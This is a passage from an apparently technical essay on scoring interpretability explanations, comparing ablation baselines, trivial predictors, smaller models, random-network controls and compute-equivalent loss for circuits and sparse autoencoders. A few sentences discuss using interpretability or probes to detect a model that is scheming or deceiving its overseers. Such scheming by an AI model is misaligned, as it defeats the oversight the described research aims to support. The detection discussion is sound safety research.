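| Later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Zero ablation would have done no better than chance on the year task. Across the four tasks, choosing the wrong circuit lost a median of 14 percentage points of behaviour with zero ablation, compared with 3 with mean ablation and 1 with resampling.

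However, the comparison favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit was better. If the three methods measure different things, a circuit can be better by one method and worse by another without either result being wrong. The results for mean and zero ablation would then reflect both errors and different standards for what the circuit should do.

The resampling column does not have this problem, but it still shows error rates of 4% to 8%. Some of these errors may arise because the two measures differ. A small change in probabilities can reverse the model's answer when two answers are nearly tied, while a large change may leave the answer the same when they are far apart. The error rate with resampling was higher, between 13% and 24%, among circuits that four search algorithms had found for these tasks.

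Geng and colleagues also studied ten small models with known mechanisms. They compared the known circuit with edited versions and counted how often a version that reproduced the model's behaviour less well scored better. This error rate ranged from 0% to 9.3% for resampling, from 0% to 15.6% for mean ablation, and from 0% to 77.2% for zero ablation.

This is stronger evidence that zero ablation can mislead. In one model, it scored the worse circuit higher in 72% of comparisons, and those worse circuits matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the better ones. Mean ablation made no errors in that model. Across the ten models, mean ablation made fewer errors than resampling in four, more in four and the same number in two, even though the standard for deciding which circuit was better used resampling.

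Even so, the known models don't completely rule out the possibility that different ablation methods test different things. Components outside a known circuit may supply a constant, like the positions in the X-Proportion model. Zero ablation would remove that constant and make the known circuit fail, while an edited circuit that happened to include the component supplying it would still work. That result would be useful to a researcher who thinks the constant is part of the mechanism.

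To find out why the scores favoured worse circuits, Geng and colleagues chose 100 of these errors that also appeared on new prompts. They restored some of the full model's normal signals outside both circuits and scored the circuits again. In 96 cases, restoring a particular set of signals reversed the ranking on both the original and the new prompts. In 60, restoring about 5% of the signal groups was enough.

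The result supports Li and Janson's idea that an ablation can do harm by feeding unsuitable values to the remaining parts. The result also applies to resampling, since 49 of the 50 resampling errors were reversible, even though each replacement value came from a real prompt. But the researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals per case, and they acknowledge that a restored signal may give a circuit information it could not have computed itself. So although restoring signals can show why a ranking went wrong, it isn't a fair way to score a circuit.

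### What would settle the disagreement

Researchers have not agreed on a standard ablation method. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same ablation procedure. In 2026, Arora and colleagues used mean ablation in all their circuit tests, *Circuit Condensation* used counterfactual ablation, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used mainly zero ablation.

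One response is to report several tests, as Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) do in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, where their software runs six checks on each circuit. They justify this partly by citing Miller and colleagues for the claim that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. Miller and colleagues' evidence is mostly about the scores of individual circuits and which circuit is correct, so Geng and colleagues' results are more relevant to rankings. Running several checks will expose a disagreement, but researchers still have to decide what it means.

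Extending Geng and colleagues' experiment could help show whether ablation methods disagree because of error or because they measure different things. They used resampling to determine which circuit was better, then tested three scores against that standard. Researchers could repeat the comparison with mean and zero ablation as the standard, giving nine combinations. If each score did best against its own standard, the methods would probably be measuring different things. If one score predicted all three standards better than the others did, the others would probably contain more error. Researchers should also include optimal ablation, with its constants fitted on separate prompts.

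The known models should also include cases in which the methods ought to disagree. A compiled model could receive its positions from one component, a constant from another and the information that varies between inputs from a third. Researchers would state in advance which of these the circuit has to supply, so any ablation method that yielded a different circuit from the one this choice implies would be wrong. Adding backup components would show whether the result depends on self-repair.

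Success on such models would not guarantee success on ordinary language models, whose mechanisms are unknown and probably less tidy. The most independent check of a circuit in an ordinary model is to test what it predicts about the model with nothing ablated. For example, the circuit for nested lists implied that the intact model would close too few brackets after a very long list, and it did. If two ablation methods produced different circuits for the same task, researchers could look for inputs on which the circuits imply different mistakes and see which mistake the model makes.

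## The case for trivial predictors and smaller models as baselines

Ablation baselines come from damaging the network under study. Some researchers prefer to set 0% at the performance of a trivial predictor, which anyone could build without knowing how the network works. It might always give the same answer, or look up each token in a table of frequencies. They give an explanation credit only for performance beyond that level, since matching it takes no insight into the network.

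### The parenthesis checker

Redwood Research unintentionally provided one of the clearest arguments for this position. Its researchers studied a small transformer, with three layers of two attention heads each, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. On random strings, 26% of which were balanced, the model was right 99.99% of the time and had a loss of 0.0003 nats.

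They hypothesized that the model applies two tests. One checks that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds. The other reads from the right and checks that opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones. The researchers assigned the first test to two heads and the second to another, and checked these claims by causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that a hypothesis treats as interchangeable. They set 0% at a loss of 4.30, which they got by shuffling the correct answers so that each prediction was compared with the answer to a random string.

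With the most detailed version of the hypothesis, the loss was 1.22, so the score was

1 − (1.22 − 0.0003)/(4.30 − 0.0003) = 72%.

A predictor that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573.

On the researchers' scale, this constant guess scores 87%.

| Source of the predictions | Loss | Score against shuffled answers | Score against the constant guess |
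|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Hypothesis about the three heads | 0.30 | 93% | 47% |
| Same hypothesis without the check on the first parenthesis | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| Constant guess of 26% | 0.573 | 87% | 0% |
| Most detailed hypothesis | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

Shuffling raises the loss so much because the model is very confident. Its answer disagrees with a random string's answer 2 × 0.26 × 0.74 = 38% of the time, so a loss of 4.30 means that each disagreement adds about 11 nats. That corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 1 in 70,000, which is lower than the constant guess ever gives it.

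The second and third rows show the disadvantage of the shuffled baseline. The researchers remarked that they would not have learned from the 88% score alone that their hypothesis needed the check on the first parenthesis. They would have noticed this with a score of 8%. They also tried feeding two of the heads the output of an earlier head on a random string, which should have been very harmful if that output mattered, but the score fell only from 88% to 84%. Measured against the constant guess, the same change lowers the score from about 10% to about −20%.

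In a comment on the experiment, one of the researchers pointed out that the constant guess did better than the most detailed hypothesis, but argued the hypothesis was still meaningful. Causal scrubbing mixes real activations, so the model stays confident and its mistakes add a lot to the loss. The loss can therefore be high even when the predictions contain a lot of information about the answer. The researcher proposed correcting the predictions by multiplying the model's logit by one fitted number and adding another, and expected the corrected predictions to do much better than a constant guess.

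An overconfident model can have a higher loss than a constant guess even when most of its answers are right. If a model is right 90% of the time and gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 100,000 when it is wrong, its loss is about 0.1 × 11.5 = 1.15, twice that of the constant guess. Lowering its confidence to 90% reduces the loss to 0.33 without changing any answers. The experiment also contains some evidence of this. An intermediate hypothesis had a loss of 0.56, barely better than the constant guess, but its accuracy was 87%, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

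A commenter replied that it could be reasonable to evaluate models in ways that leave them worse than a constant guess, but that nobody else should be expected to care about the scores without very extensive justification, including adversarial tests. One of the experiment's results shows why an adversary might be needed. When the researchers made a claim about one head more specific, its score rose from 77% to 84%, although a more specific claim should be harder to satisfy. The score rose because the extra swaps had diluted a misleading signal. The researchers concluded that the increase was not legitimate and suggested letting an adversary demand that certain activations come from the same input.

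The proposed correction also undermines the shuffled baseline. If researchers correct the explanation's predictions for overconfidence, they should also correct the shuffled predictions that define a score of 0%. Shuffling makes the predictions unrelated to the answers, so the best correction ignores them and always outputs 26%, which turns the baseline into the constant guess. With this baseline, the 90% accurate model in the example would score 1 − 0.33/0.573, or about 43%.

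### Uniform, unigram and bigram losses

For language models, the simplest trivial predictor gives every token the same probability. Its loss is ln V for a vocabulary of V tokens, or 10.8 for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

A unigram predictor gives each token a fixed probability equal to its frequency in some training text. If p(w) is that frequency and q(w) is the frequency of the same token in the test text, the loss is

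−Σ q(w) ln p(w).

A bigram predictor also looks at the previous token. To build one, researchers count how often each token v occurs and how often w comes next, and set

p(w | v) = n(v, w)/n(v).

The loss is the average of −ln p(w | v) over the test text. A pair that never occurred in the training text would get a probability of zero and make the loss infinite, so in practice researchers mix in the unigram frequencies:

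λp(w | v) + (1 − λ)p(w),

where they choose λ, a number between 0 and 1, using separate text.

For example, in a long text that repeats "the cat the dog", half the tokens are "the", and a quarter each are "cat" and "dog". The uniform loss is ln 3, or 1.10. The unigram loss is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 4, or 1.04. A bigram predictor can predict "the" with certainty after either animal, so it incurs loss only on the token after "the", and its average loss is ½ ln 2, or 0.35. A predictor that used the previous two tokens could also predict which animal came next, so its loss would be zero.

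Predicting real text well takes more than the last two words. In 1992, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues trained a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, on 583 million words. Its cross-entropy was 1.75 bits per character on the Brown Corpus, a balanced sample of printed English with 5.96 million characters. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 large language model, reaches 0.667 bits per byte on web pages. A byte is roughly a character in English, but the texts differ, so the comparison is approximate.

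Converting these figures to nats per token requires the average token length. At four characters per token, which is typical for English, the trigram model's loss would be 1.75 × ln 2 × 4, or about 4.9 nats, and Chinchilla's would be about 1.8. Zeroing the residual stream of Gemma-7B results in far higher losses, from 12.5 to 30.4.

### A limit on residual-stream ablation

The unigram predictor has a special relationship to ablation of the residual stream. If researchers replace the whole residual stream with the same vector at every position, the later layers receive no information about the text, so the model outputs one fixed distribution p whatever it reads. Its loss is

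−Σ q(w) ln p(w) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p),

where H(q) = −Σ q(w) ln q(w) is the entropy of the test text's token frequencies, and the second term is the KL divergence of p from those frequencies. That divergence cannot be negative, so the loss is at least H(q). This is the loss of a unigram predictor with exactly the right frequencies.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and even optimal ablation with a single constant therefore cannot beat a perfect unigram predictor at this site. A researcher who wants the best baseline that uses none of the preceding text can count tokens instead of searching for a replacement vector. The bigram predictor is a stricter baseline, because scoring against it gives an explanation no credit for information that the current token alone provides.

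### One SAE against several baselines

The gated SAE in the residual stream at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, for example, raises the loss from 2.54 to 3.01 and scores 98.3% against zero ablation. In the table below, the zero-ablation and uniform losses are exact for this model. The trigram loss comes from the rough conversion above, and the unigram, bigram and smaller-model losses are assumptions made for this calculation.

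| Baseline | Baseline loss | Score of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 30.36 | 98% |
| Uniform predictor | 12.45 | 95% |
| Unigram predictor | 7.5 (assumed) | 91% |
| Bigram predictor | 5.5 (assumed) | 84% |
| Word trigram model | 4.9 (converted) | 80% |
| Smaller language model | 3.2 (assumed) | 29% |

As with optimal ablation, a small gap makes the score unstable. If the smaller model's loss were 3.0 instead of 3.2, the SAE would score −3%.

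However, a trivial predictor can also be a much weaker baseline than zero ablation. Zeroing the MLP at layer 13 of the same model raises the loss by only 0.045 nats, so the model without this MLP is still far better than any table of token pairs. With the assumed bigram loss as the baseline, deleting the MLP would score 98.5%, and the SAE that scores 47% against zero ablation would score 99.2%.

If an explanation should get credit only for what takes insight, the baseline should be the lowest loss achievable without insight. For an explanation of the whole residual stream, that could be the loss of a bigram predictor. For an explanation of a single layer, it could be the loss of the original model with that layer deleted or replaced by a constant. A researcher could calculate several such losses and use the lowest.

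### GPT-2, GPT-4 and the 98% claim

A smaller language model is a much stronger baseline than a frequency table, and training one requires no understanding of the larger model's internals. In the December 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues debated whether an explanation should have to beat a smaller model. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on causal scrubbing, thought the usual standards were far too low. Nanda was more optimistic about the field.

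Shlegeris objected to mean ablation, and Gao later objected to zero ablation, because an explanation can score very highly without covering any of the abilities that make a model "actually smart". GPT-2 small already closes most of the loss gap between mean ablation and GPT-4, because much of the loss depends on simple things such as basic syntax. If the loss were 8 with mean ablation, 3 for GPT-2 small and 2 for GPT-4, GPT-2 small would score 83%.

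Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than about 98% of its performance on web text, relative to a unigram or bigram predictor, performs only about as well as GPT-3.5, the previous generation. An explanation that recovered 90% might therefore cover only abilities that raise no safety concerns. Greenblatt called 98% a ballpark figure and said the numbers needed double-checking.

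The 98% figure cannot be exactly right for both baselines. Suppose the losses are 7.5 nats for the unigram predictor, 5.5 for the bigram predictor and 2 for the full model. A score of 98% against the unigram predictor then corresponds to a 0.11-nat increase in loss over the full model, and the same increase gives a score of about 97% against the bigram predictor. This hardly affects the argument, which depends only on the gap between two generations of models being small compared with the gap between either of them and a frequency table.

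Nanda called the 98% figure a compelling point. He had earlier asked whether a better metric would be the share of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 that an explanation accounts for. Shlegeris answered that this would be "just a rescaling" of the score against unigram statistics and would not settle how high the score has to be.

Switching the baseline from a trivial predictor to a smaller model multiplies every score's shortfall from 100% by the same factor, just as switching between two ablation baselines does. Greenblatt estimates that the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is 2% of the gap between a trivial predictor and GPT-4, which would make the factor 50.

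| Score against a trivial predictor | Score against GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| 90% | −400% |
| 98% | 0% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.6% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% |

Each row describes one explanation in two ways. The second column makes it much easier to see that 90% is a poor result for someone who wants to understand what GPT-4 added, but it doesn't show whether 50% or 80% would be enough.

### How high the score should be

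The participants disagreed widely about the threshold. Greenblatt thought about 99% was right for large models, which is halfway between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the table. Nanda's example of the best existing explanation of one component's behaviour on all text was for an attention head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating earlier words. Restricting the head to this kind of behaviour kept 77% of its effect on the loss, and a more specific account kept 30% to 40%. Shlegeris did not consider 30% to 40% a complete explanation and thought the standard might need to be "many nines of reliability".

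A standard of 99% could also be unattainable. In the comments on the dialogue, Rohin Shah wrote that existing methods reach 99% only by including a large fraction of the model, so the circuit loses the simplicity researchers wanted. Shah suspected that this happens because the models really are messy. Another commenter, John Wentworth, blamed primitive methods and thought researchers should keep investigating whatever their explanation leaves out until they reach 99%.

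How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Greenblatt and Shlegeris mostly had ambitious uses in mind, such as ruling out that a model is scheming. Shah was not convinced that an explanation has to reach 99% to be useful. By the time podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda had moved from hoping that researchers would fully reverse-engineer models to seeing interpretability as one useful tool among many.

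Using a smaller model as 0% can also hide achievements. Greenblatt wrote in the dialogue that it would be very impressive to explain GPT-2 medium's components well enough that the model still performed as well as GPT-2 small after every component was replaced by its explanation. With GPT-2 small as the baseline, that result would score 0%, even though people would understand the replacement and nobody understands GPT-2 small. A smaller model is therefore a good baseline for testing whether an explanation covers what the larger model added, but a poor one for testing whether researchers have explained anything at all.

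### Differences concentrated in a few predictions

Nanda's main reply to the 98% argument was that two models with the same average loss can have very different abilities. Nanda thought much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right, and little from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. Nanda recalled that *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* found something similar in much smaller models, where the larger ones mainly predicted more tokens with near-zero loss.

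Suppose GPT-3.5's average loss is 0.08 nats higher than GPT-4's. The whole difference could come from 1 token in 100, on which GPT-3.5 loses 8 nats by giving the right answer a probability of about 1 in 3,000. Replacing part of GPT-4 might also raise its average loss by 0.08 nats, but by lowering the probability of every correct token by about 8%. The altered GPT-4 would then have the same average loss as GPT-3.5 but keep nearly all the abilities that GPT-3.5 lacks.

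A replacement could also preserve the common words perfectly and fail on the tokens that only GPT-4 gets right. Nanda's reply therefore shows that an explanation scoring below 98% may still capture GPT-4's distinctive abilities, but not that a typical explanation does. Researchers could check by separately measuring how much the replacement worsens predictions on tokens where the larger model does much better than the smaller one.

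In a related comment, Conmy suggested that if a new model's dangerous abilities appear suddenly, an explanation might raise the loss by much more than the difference between two generations and still retain more of those abilities than the older model has. Greenblatt understood the intuition but doubted that it would make much difference.

### Narrow tasks

Another way to avoid giving credit for basic syntax is to test an explanation on a task that weaker models can't do. Conmy argued that performance on all text doesn't matter if researchers want SAEs to explain behaviour on narrow tasks. Greenblatt agreed in principle, and gave an example using APPS, a set of programming problems. If GPT-4 solves 50% of the problems at one level of difficulty and GPT-3.5 solves 20%, an explanation of GPT-4 that preserved 40% accuracy would be impressive. With zero accuracy as the baseline, the explanation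 would score 40/50, or 80%, and GPT-3.5 would score 40%. With GPT-3.5 as the baseline, the explanation would score (40 − 20)/(50 − 20), or 67%.

Greenblatt expected 80% of the accuracy on such a task to be much harder to preserve than 80% of the loss on web text. Small errors accumulate over a long answer. If a correct program has 200 tokens and a replacement adds a 1% chance of a program-breaking mistake at each token, about 13% of the programs will still be correct.

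Shlegeris suggested turning the idea into a research project. Researchers would choose a task on which a large model is vastly better than a small one, and look for an explanation that recovers 80% of the difference. Nanda proposed using difficult multiple-choice questions and looking for a circuit that keeps 80% of the large model's advantage when everything outside it is ablated. Greenblatt thought this was far harder than anything the field had done. Shlegeris added that a small set of components with the right performance would not be an explanation unless researchers could describe what the components do.

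Narrow tasks need their own trivial baselines. The parenthesis checker does a narrow task, and comparison with a constant guess was enough to make the explanation look weak. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gets 25%, and always choosing the option that is most often correct may do slightly better.

For practical uses, the trivial competitor may be another method rather than another model. Habryka suggested in the dialogue that researchers could look for obvious scheming by asking a model an innocuous question and checking whether neurons associated with deception became active. Greenblatt replied that training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, would be more effective. A probe requires no account of individual neurons or SAE features, so interpretability should get credit only if it outperforms a probe. Nanda agreed that a probe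 was the obvious thing to try first.

In the comments, Sam Marks described a case where a probe might not be enough. Suppose a model represents both "this is true" and "people believe this", and the two agree on every example that researchers can label. A probe trained on those examples could learn either one. Knowing how the model computes each signal might show which is which. Greenblatt doubted that current methods could make such fine distinctions reliably.

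### Random networks as controls

Text has a lot of structure, so an SAE might find sensible-looking features even in a network that has learned nothing. Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on a dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues, illustrated the worry with an imaginary model that draws animals. Its later layers use only 50 quantities, such as size, furriness and tail length. An SAE trained on those layers might still find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because animals come in distinct kinds, even though the layers have no separate representation of a giraffe.

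Marks responded with an experiment, run with Aaron Mueller and David Bau, that addresses part of this worry. They trained SAEs on the MLP layers of Pythia-70M, then replaced the model's weights with random numbers and trained new SAEs. The features from the random network looked much worse. The most interesting ones each responded to a single token, such as "man", and most features responded to more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern. When they randomised everything except the embedding, the best features responded to a few related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making".

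They also compared the SAEs' features. Two SAEs trained from different random starting points on the same trained network had an average feature similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical directions. Marks remembered the similarity between SAEs from the trained and random networks as below 0.3. The SAEs had therefore found something that depended on the network's training.

Bricken and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and also found the random network's features much less interpretable than the trained network's. But in automated scoring, as Greenblatt recalled the results, a language model's descriptions of features predicted their activity about equally well for both networks. This may have been because the random network had many single-token features, which are easy to describe. After a correction for such features, the trained network scored higher.

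*Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, by Heap and colleagues, revived interest in the control in 2025 and prompted Karvonen and colleagues to add a random network to SAEBench. They trained one set of SAEs on layer 10 of the finished Pythia-1B and another on the same layer of the model before any training. Each SAE had about 16,000 features and used 100 million training tokens.

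The SAEs from the finished model did significantly better on most measures. The difference was large for sparse probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as a profession or a language. On the automated interpretability test, where a language model predicts which passages activate a feature from a description of that feature, the finished model's SAEs scored only slightly higher. Both sets of SAEs did much better than individual entries of the residual stream.

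The interpretability result shows how a random network can set the zero point of a scoring scale. Suppose the descriptions were right 80% of the time for the trained network and 75% for the random one. If guessing, which is right half the time, counts as 0%, the trained network's SAE would score (80 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 60%. If the random network counts as 0%, it would score (80 − 75)/(100 − 75), or 20%. The second score excludes whatever comes from the text and the SAE's training alone.

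The usual loss-recovered score doesn't work for a random network. Its predictions are already close to random, so zeroing an activation barely changes the loss and the denominator is close to zero. Karvonen and colleagues used KL divergence instead:

(D_zero − D_SAE)/D_zero,

where D_zero is the divergence from the original predictions after zero ablation, and D_SAE is the divergence with the SAE in place. The finished model's SAEs had much higher scores, even though they changed the model's predictions more in absolute terms. For example, a D_SAE of 0.5 and a D_zero of 10 would give 95%, while values of 0.01 and 0.05 would give 80%. A random network has few meaningful predictions to disturb, so an SAE can do little damage to it without capturing much.

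Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing the features for one concept harms a probe for that concept without harming probes for other concepts. The random network scored better on this measure, but Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the result, because probes on the random network were less accurate to begin with. They designed most of their measures to compare SAEs on the same model. Even the sparse-probing comparison partly reflects a difference between the networks, since probes on the whole residual stream were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one.

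Beating a random network is also only limited evidence for an explanation. In Bushnaq's example, training gives the later layers information about animals that a random network would lack or represent less clearly. An SAE could do much better on the trained model than on a random one and still divide the model's 50 quantities into animal species that the model doesn't use.

Randomising the network tests whether its training matters. To test whether the SAE's training matters, researchers have to keep the network and replace the SAE with a simpler way of dividing up the network's activations. Karvonen and colleagues did this with principal component analysis (PCA), which describes activations by the directions in which they vary most. Features from a published set of SAEs for Gemma 2 were significantly more interpretable than principal components, MLP neurons or entries of the residual stream.

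PCA with all its components reconstructs every activation exactly, which no SAE did. It therefore recovers 100% of the loss whether the baseline is zero ablation, a bigram predictor or GPT-3.5. But it uses about as many active components as the activation has dimensions, so its description of the activation is no simpler than the activation itself.

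## The case for measuring lost performance in training compute

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives two scores for the same SAE. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained this SAE, which has 16 million features, on GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. It scored 98.2% against zero ablation when spliced into the model. The researchers also estimated that an ordinary language model would reach the altered GPT-4's loss with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), lists this tenfold drop in equivalent compute among the method's limitations and omits the 98.2% score.

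Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure because raw losses are hard to interpret. If an SAE adds 0.1 nats, a reader can't easily tell whether that is a lot. A percentage relative to zero ablation provides a reference point, but it is far too lenient in the residual stream. The compute figure compares the altered model with a working language model instead of one broken by zero ablation.

Like the other scores, compute-equivalent loss assigns 100% to the original model. It doesn't require a baseline loss to define 0%, but researchers do need to know how the loss of ordinary models falls as their training compute grows.

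### Converting a loss into compute

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They fitted the final losses with a formula, or scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because the previous words don't fully determine the next one. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. People usually call this the Chinchilla law, after the model the team trained to test its conclusions.

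Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give the consequences. The best N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Both terms of the law then shrink at the same rate, so the lowest loss for a given budget is

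L(C) = E + kC^(−a), where a = αβ/(α + β).

Solving for C gives C = (k/(L − E))^(1/a). Dividing the compute for the altered model's loss by the compute for the original loss removes k:

compute fraction = ((L_original − E)/(L_replaced − E))^(1/a).

Suppose an SAE raises a model's loss from 2.0 to 2.1 nats. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so a is 0.154. The compute fraction is (0.31/0.41)^(1/0.154), or about 16%. More compute could remove at most 0.31 nats from the original model's loss, so the SAE's 0.1 nats is about a third of the possible improvement, even though it is only 5% of the total loss. Raising the ratio to the power 1/a, about 6.5, then reduces it from 0.76 to 0.16.

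The formula also works in reverse. A model with compute fraction f has a loss of

E + (L_original − E) × f^(−a).

For a model with an original loss of 2, a compute fraction of 10% corresponds to a 0.13-nat rise in loss. If the same SAE scored 98.2% against zero ablation, zero ablation would have to raise the loss by 0.13/0.018, or about 7 nats. This rise is slightly less than the smallest rises from zeroing the residual stream in Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B, so GPT-4's two scores are compatible.

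### The effect of the irreducible loss

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the published constants were wrong. They reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a graph, then refitted the same formula. Part of the error came from rounding β to 0.28. Its value in Hoffmann and colleagues' own files is 0.2849, and the rounding inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The original fitting program had also stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed.

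The new fit has E = 1.8172, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which makes a = 0.178. The table applies several versions of the law to the same rise from 2.0 to 2.1 nats.

| Scaling law | Irreducible loss E | Exponent a | Compute fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as published | 1.69 | 0.154 | 16% |
| Chinchilla, unrounded | 1.6934 | 0.155 | 16% |
| Re-estimate | 1.8172 | 0.178 | 9% |
| Re-estimate, E lower by one standard error | 1.7872 | 0.178 | 12% |
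| Re-estimate, E higher by one standard error | 1.8472 | 0.178 | 6% |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | none | 0.057 | 42% |

The re-estimate nearly halves the original 16%. The new irreducible loss alone would lower it to 6%, and the new exponent alone would raise it to 21%, so the two corrections partly cancel out.

The last row uses an earlier law from Kaplan and colleagues, L ∝ C^(−0.057), which has no term for irreducible loss. Pearce and Song attribute its small exponent to that omission, to the small models in the study, and to the exclusion of embedding parameters from the count. The row shows how generous the conversion becomes if researchers assume that more compute could eventually remove all of the loss.

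For a small rise d, the share of compute lost is approximately

d/(a × (L_original − E)).

The better the original model, the closer its loss is to E, and the more errors in E and in the measured loss matter. At a loss of 2 nats, a rise of 0.01 nats is equivalent to losing 19% of the compute by the published constants and 26% by the re-estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses from the graph only to within about 0.01 nats.

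### Bushnaq's critique of linear scales

Lucius Bushnaq has argued that both raw losses and loss recovered give a wrong sense of scale, because a nat counts the same in both measures whatever the model's original loss. Scaling laws imply that a nat's significance depends on that starting point. This table shows the compute fraction after a 0.1-nat rise in loss for models with different original losses.

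| Original loss | Published constants | Re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 8% | 1% |
| 2.0 | 16% | 9% |
| 2.5 | 47% | 46% |
| 3.0 | 62% | 63% |
| 4.0 | 76% | 78% |

The same rise in loss corresponds to a much larger cut in training compute for a strong model than for a weak one. The two sets of constants agree closely at losses of 2.5 nats and above, so the dispute over E matters mainly for the strongest models.

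Bushnaq's explanation is that a model can lose many of its features without losing much performance on average text. If an SAE captured only half of the features, or even a tenth, the loss might rise by only a small fraction of a nat. The problem should get worse as models improve. Destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-2 might change its predictions a great deal, but GPT-4 might still get most of the common tokens roughly right with only 5% of its circuits. KL divergence between the original and damaged models' predictions would understate the damage for the same reason.

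*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives an example of how raw increases in loss can mislead. The study compared checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) using crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained jointly on several networks. Replacing activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss less in a checkpoint saved after 1 billion tokens than in one saved after 286 billion. The researchers attribute this to the early checkpoint's high original loss. A reader who saw only these increases might think the crosscoder had captured the early checkpoint better.

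After the GPT-4 result came out, Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs leave a model performing as if it had been trained with 1% to 10% of its compute, or less. He said he would be quite surprised if any had reached 50% in a model that wasn't tiny. He called this a guess because few papers reported the losses needed for the conversion.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues did publish their losses for Gemma-7B, which allows a rough check. One of their gated SAEs at layer 13 raises the loss by 0.47 nats, which gives a compute fraction of about 6% with either set of constants, well within Bushnaq's range. Another at layer 6 raises the loss by only 0.031 nats, which gives about 79%. These SAEs score 98.3% and 99.8% against zero ablation, so a difference of 1.5 percentage points on that scale corresponds to a 13-fold difference in compute.

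The 79% is probably too high. The test text differed from Gemma's training data, so part of the original loss of 2.54 may come from a mismatch that more training on the same data wouldn't fix. If the irreducible loss on this text were 2.3, the layer-6 SAE would leave 51%. Bushnaq's guess could well be right for most SAEs but too pessimistic for the best ones in early layers.

### Ways to obtain the curve

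The easiest method is to use a published scaling law, as in the examples above. But its constants apply to the text and tokenizer of the original study. Gemma-7B's vocabulary is eight times as large as the Chinchilla study's, so its tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict, and E should differ.

A better method is to measure a family of smaller models on the same text as the altered model. Suppose that a model with 10% of the original's compute has a loss of 2.13, and one with 30% has a loss of 2.06. An altered model with a loss of 2.10 lies three-sevenths of the way between them. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives

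0.1 × 3^(3/7) = 16%.

This calculation doesn't need an estimate of the irreducible loss. Gao and colleagues were well placed to do it, because OpenAI had a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup. The smaller models must also be tested with the same amount of preceding text, because Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens, and predictions are harder with so little context.

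Researchers can also ask how many parameters a model would need to reach the altered model's loss if it trained on as many tokens as the original. The amount of data is then constant, so its term in the scaling law joins the irreducible loss. With F = E + B/D^β,

parameter fraction = ((L_original − F)/(L_replaced − F))^(1/α).

One set of SAEs for GPT-2 small raised the model's loss from about 3.3 to just under 3.6. A commenter pointed out that 0.3 nats is roughly the difference in loss between Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters and 410 million, about 15% as many. Someone replied that something like this was probably true, but that the GPT-2 and Pythia losses came from different texts and tokenizers. A direct comparison within the GPT-2 family was impossible because GPT-2 small is its smallest model.

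A fourth option is to keep the model's size the same and find the point in training when the original model had the same loss as the altered one. Researchers can do this with the model's own checkpoints.

These methods can give different answers even if every measurement is perfect. Suppose an SAE raised the loss of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, by 0.1 nats. By the re-estimated law, a model of the best size for its budget would match the altered Chinchilla with 6% of the compute. A smaller model trained on all 1.4 trillion tokens would need 10% of the parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model would need 10% of the tokens, so either would use 10% of the compute. The first figure is lower because the other two models are the wrong size for the amount of text they train on.

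### Checkpoints and learning-rate decay

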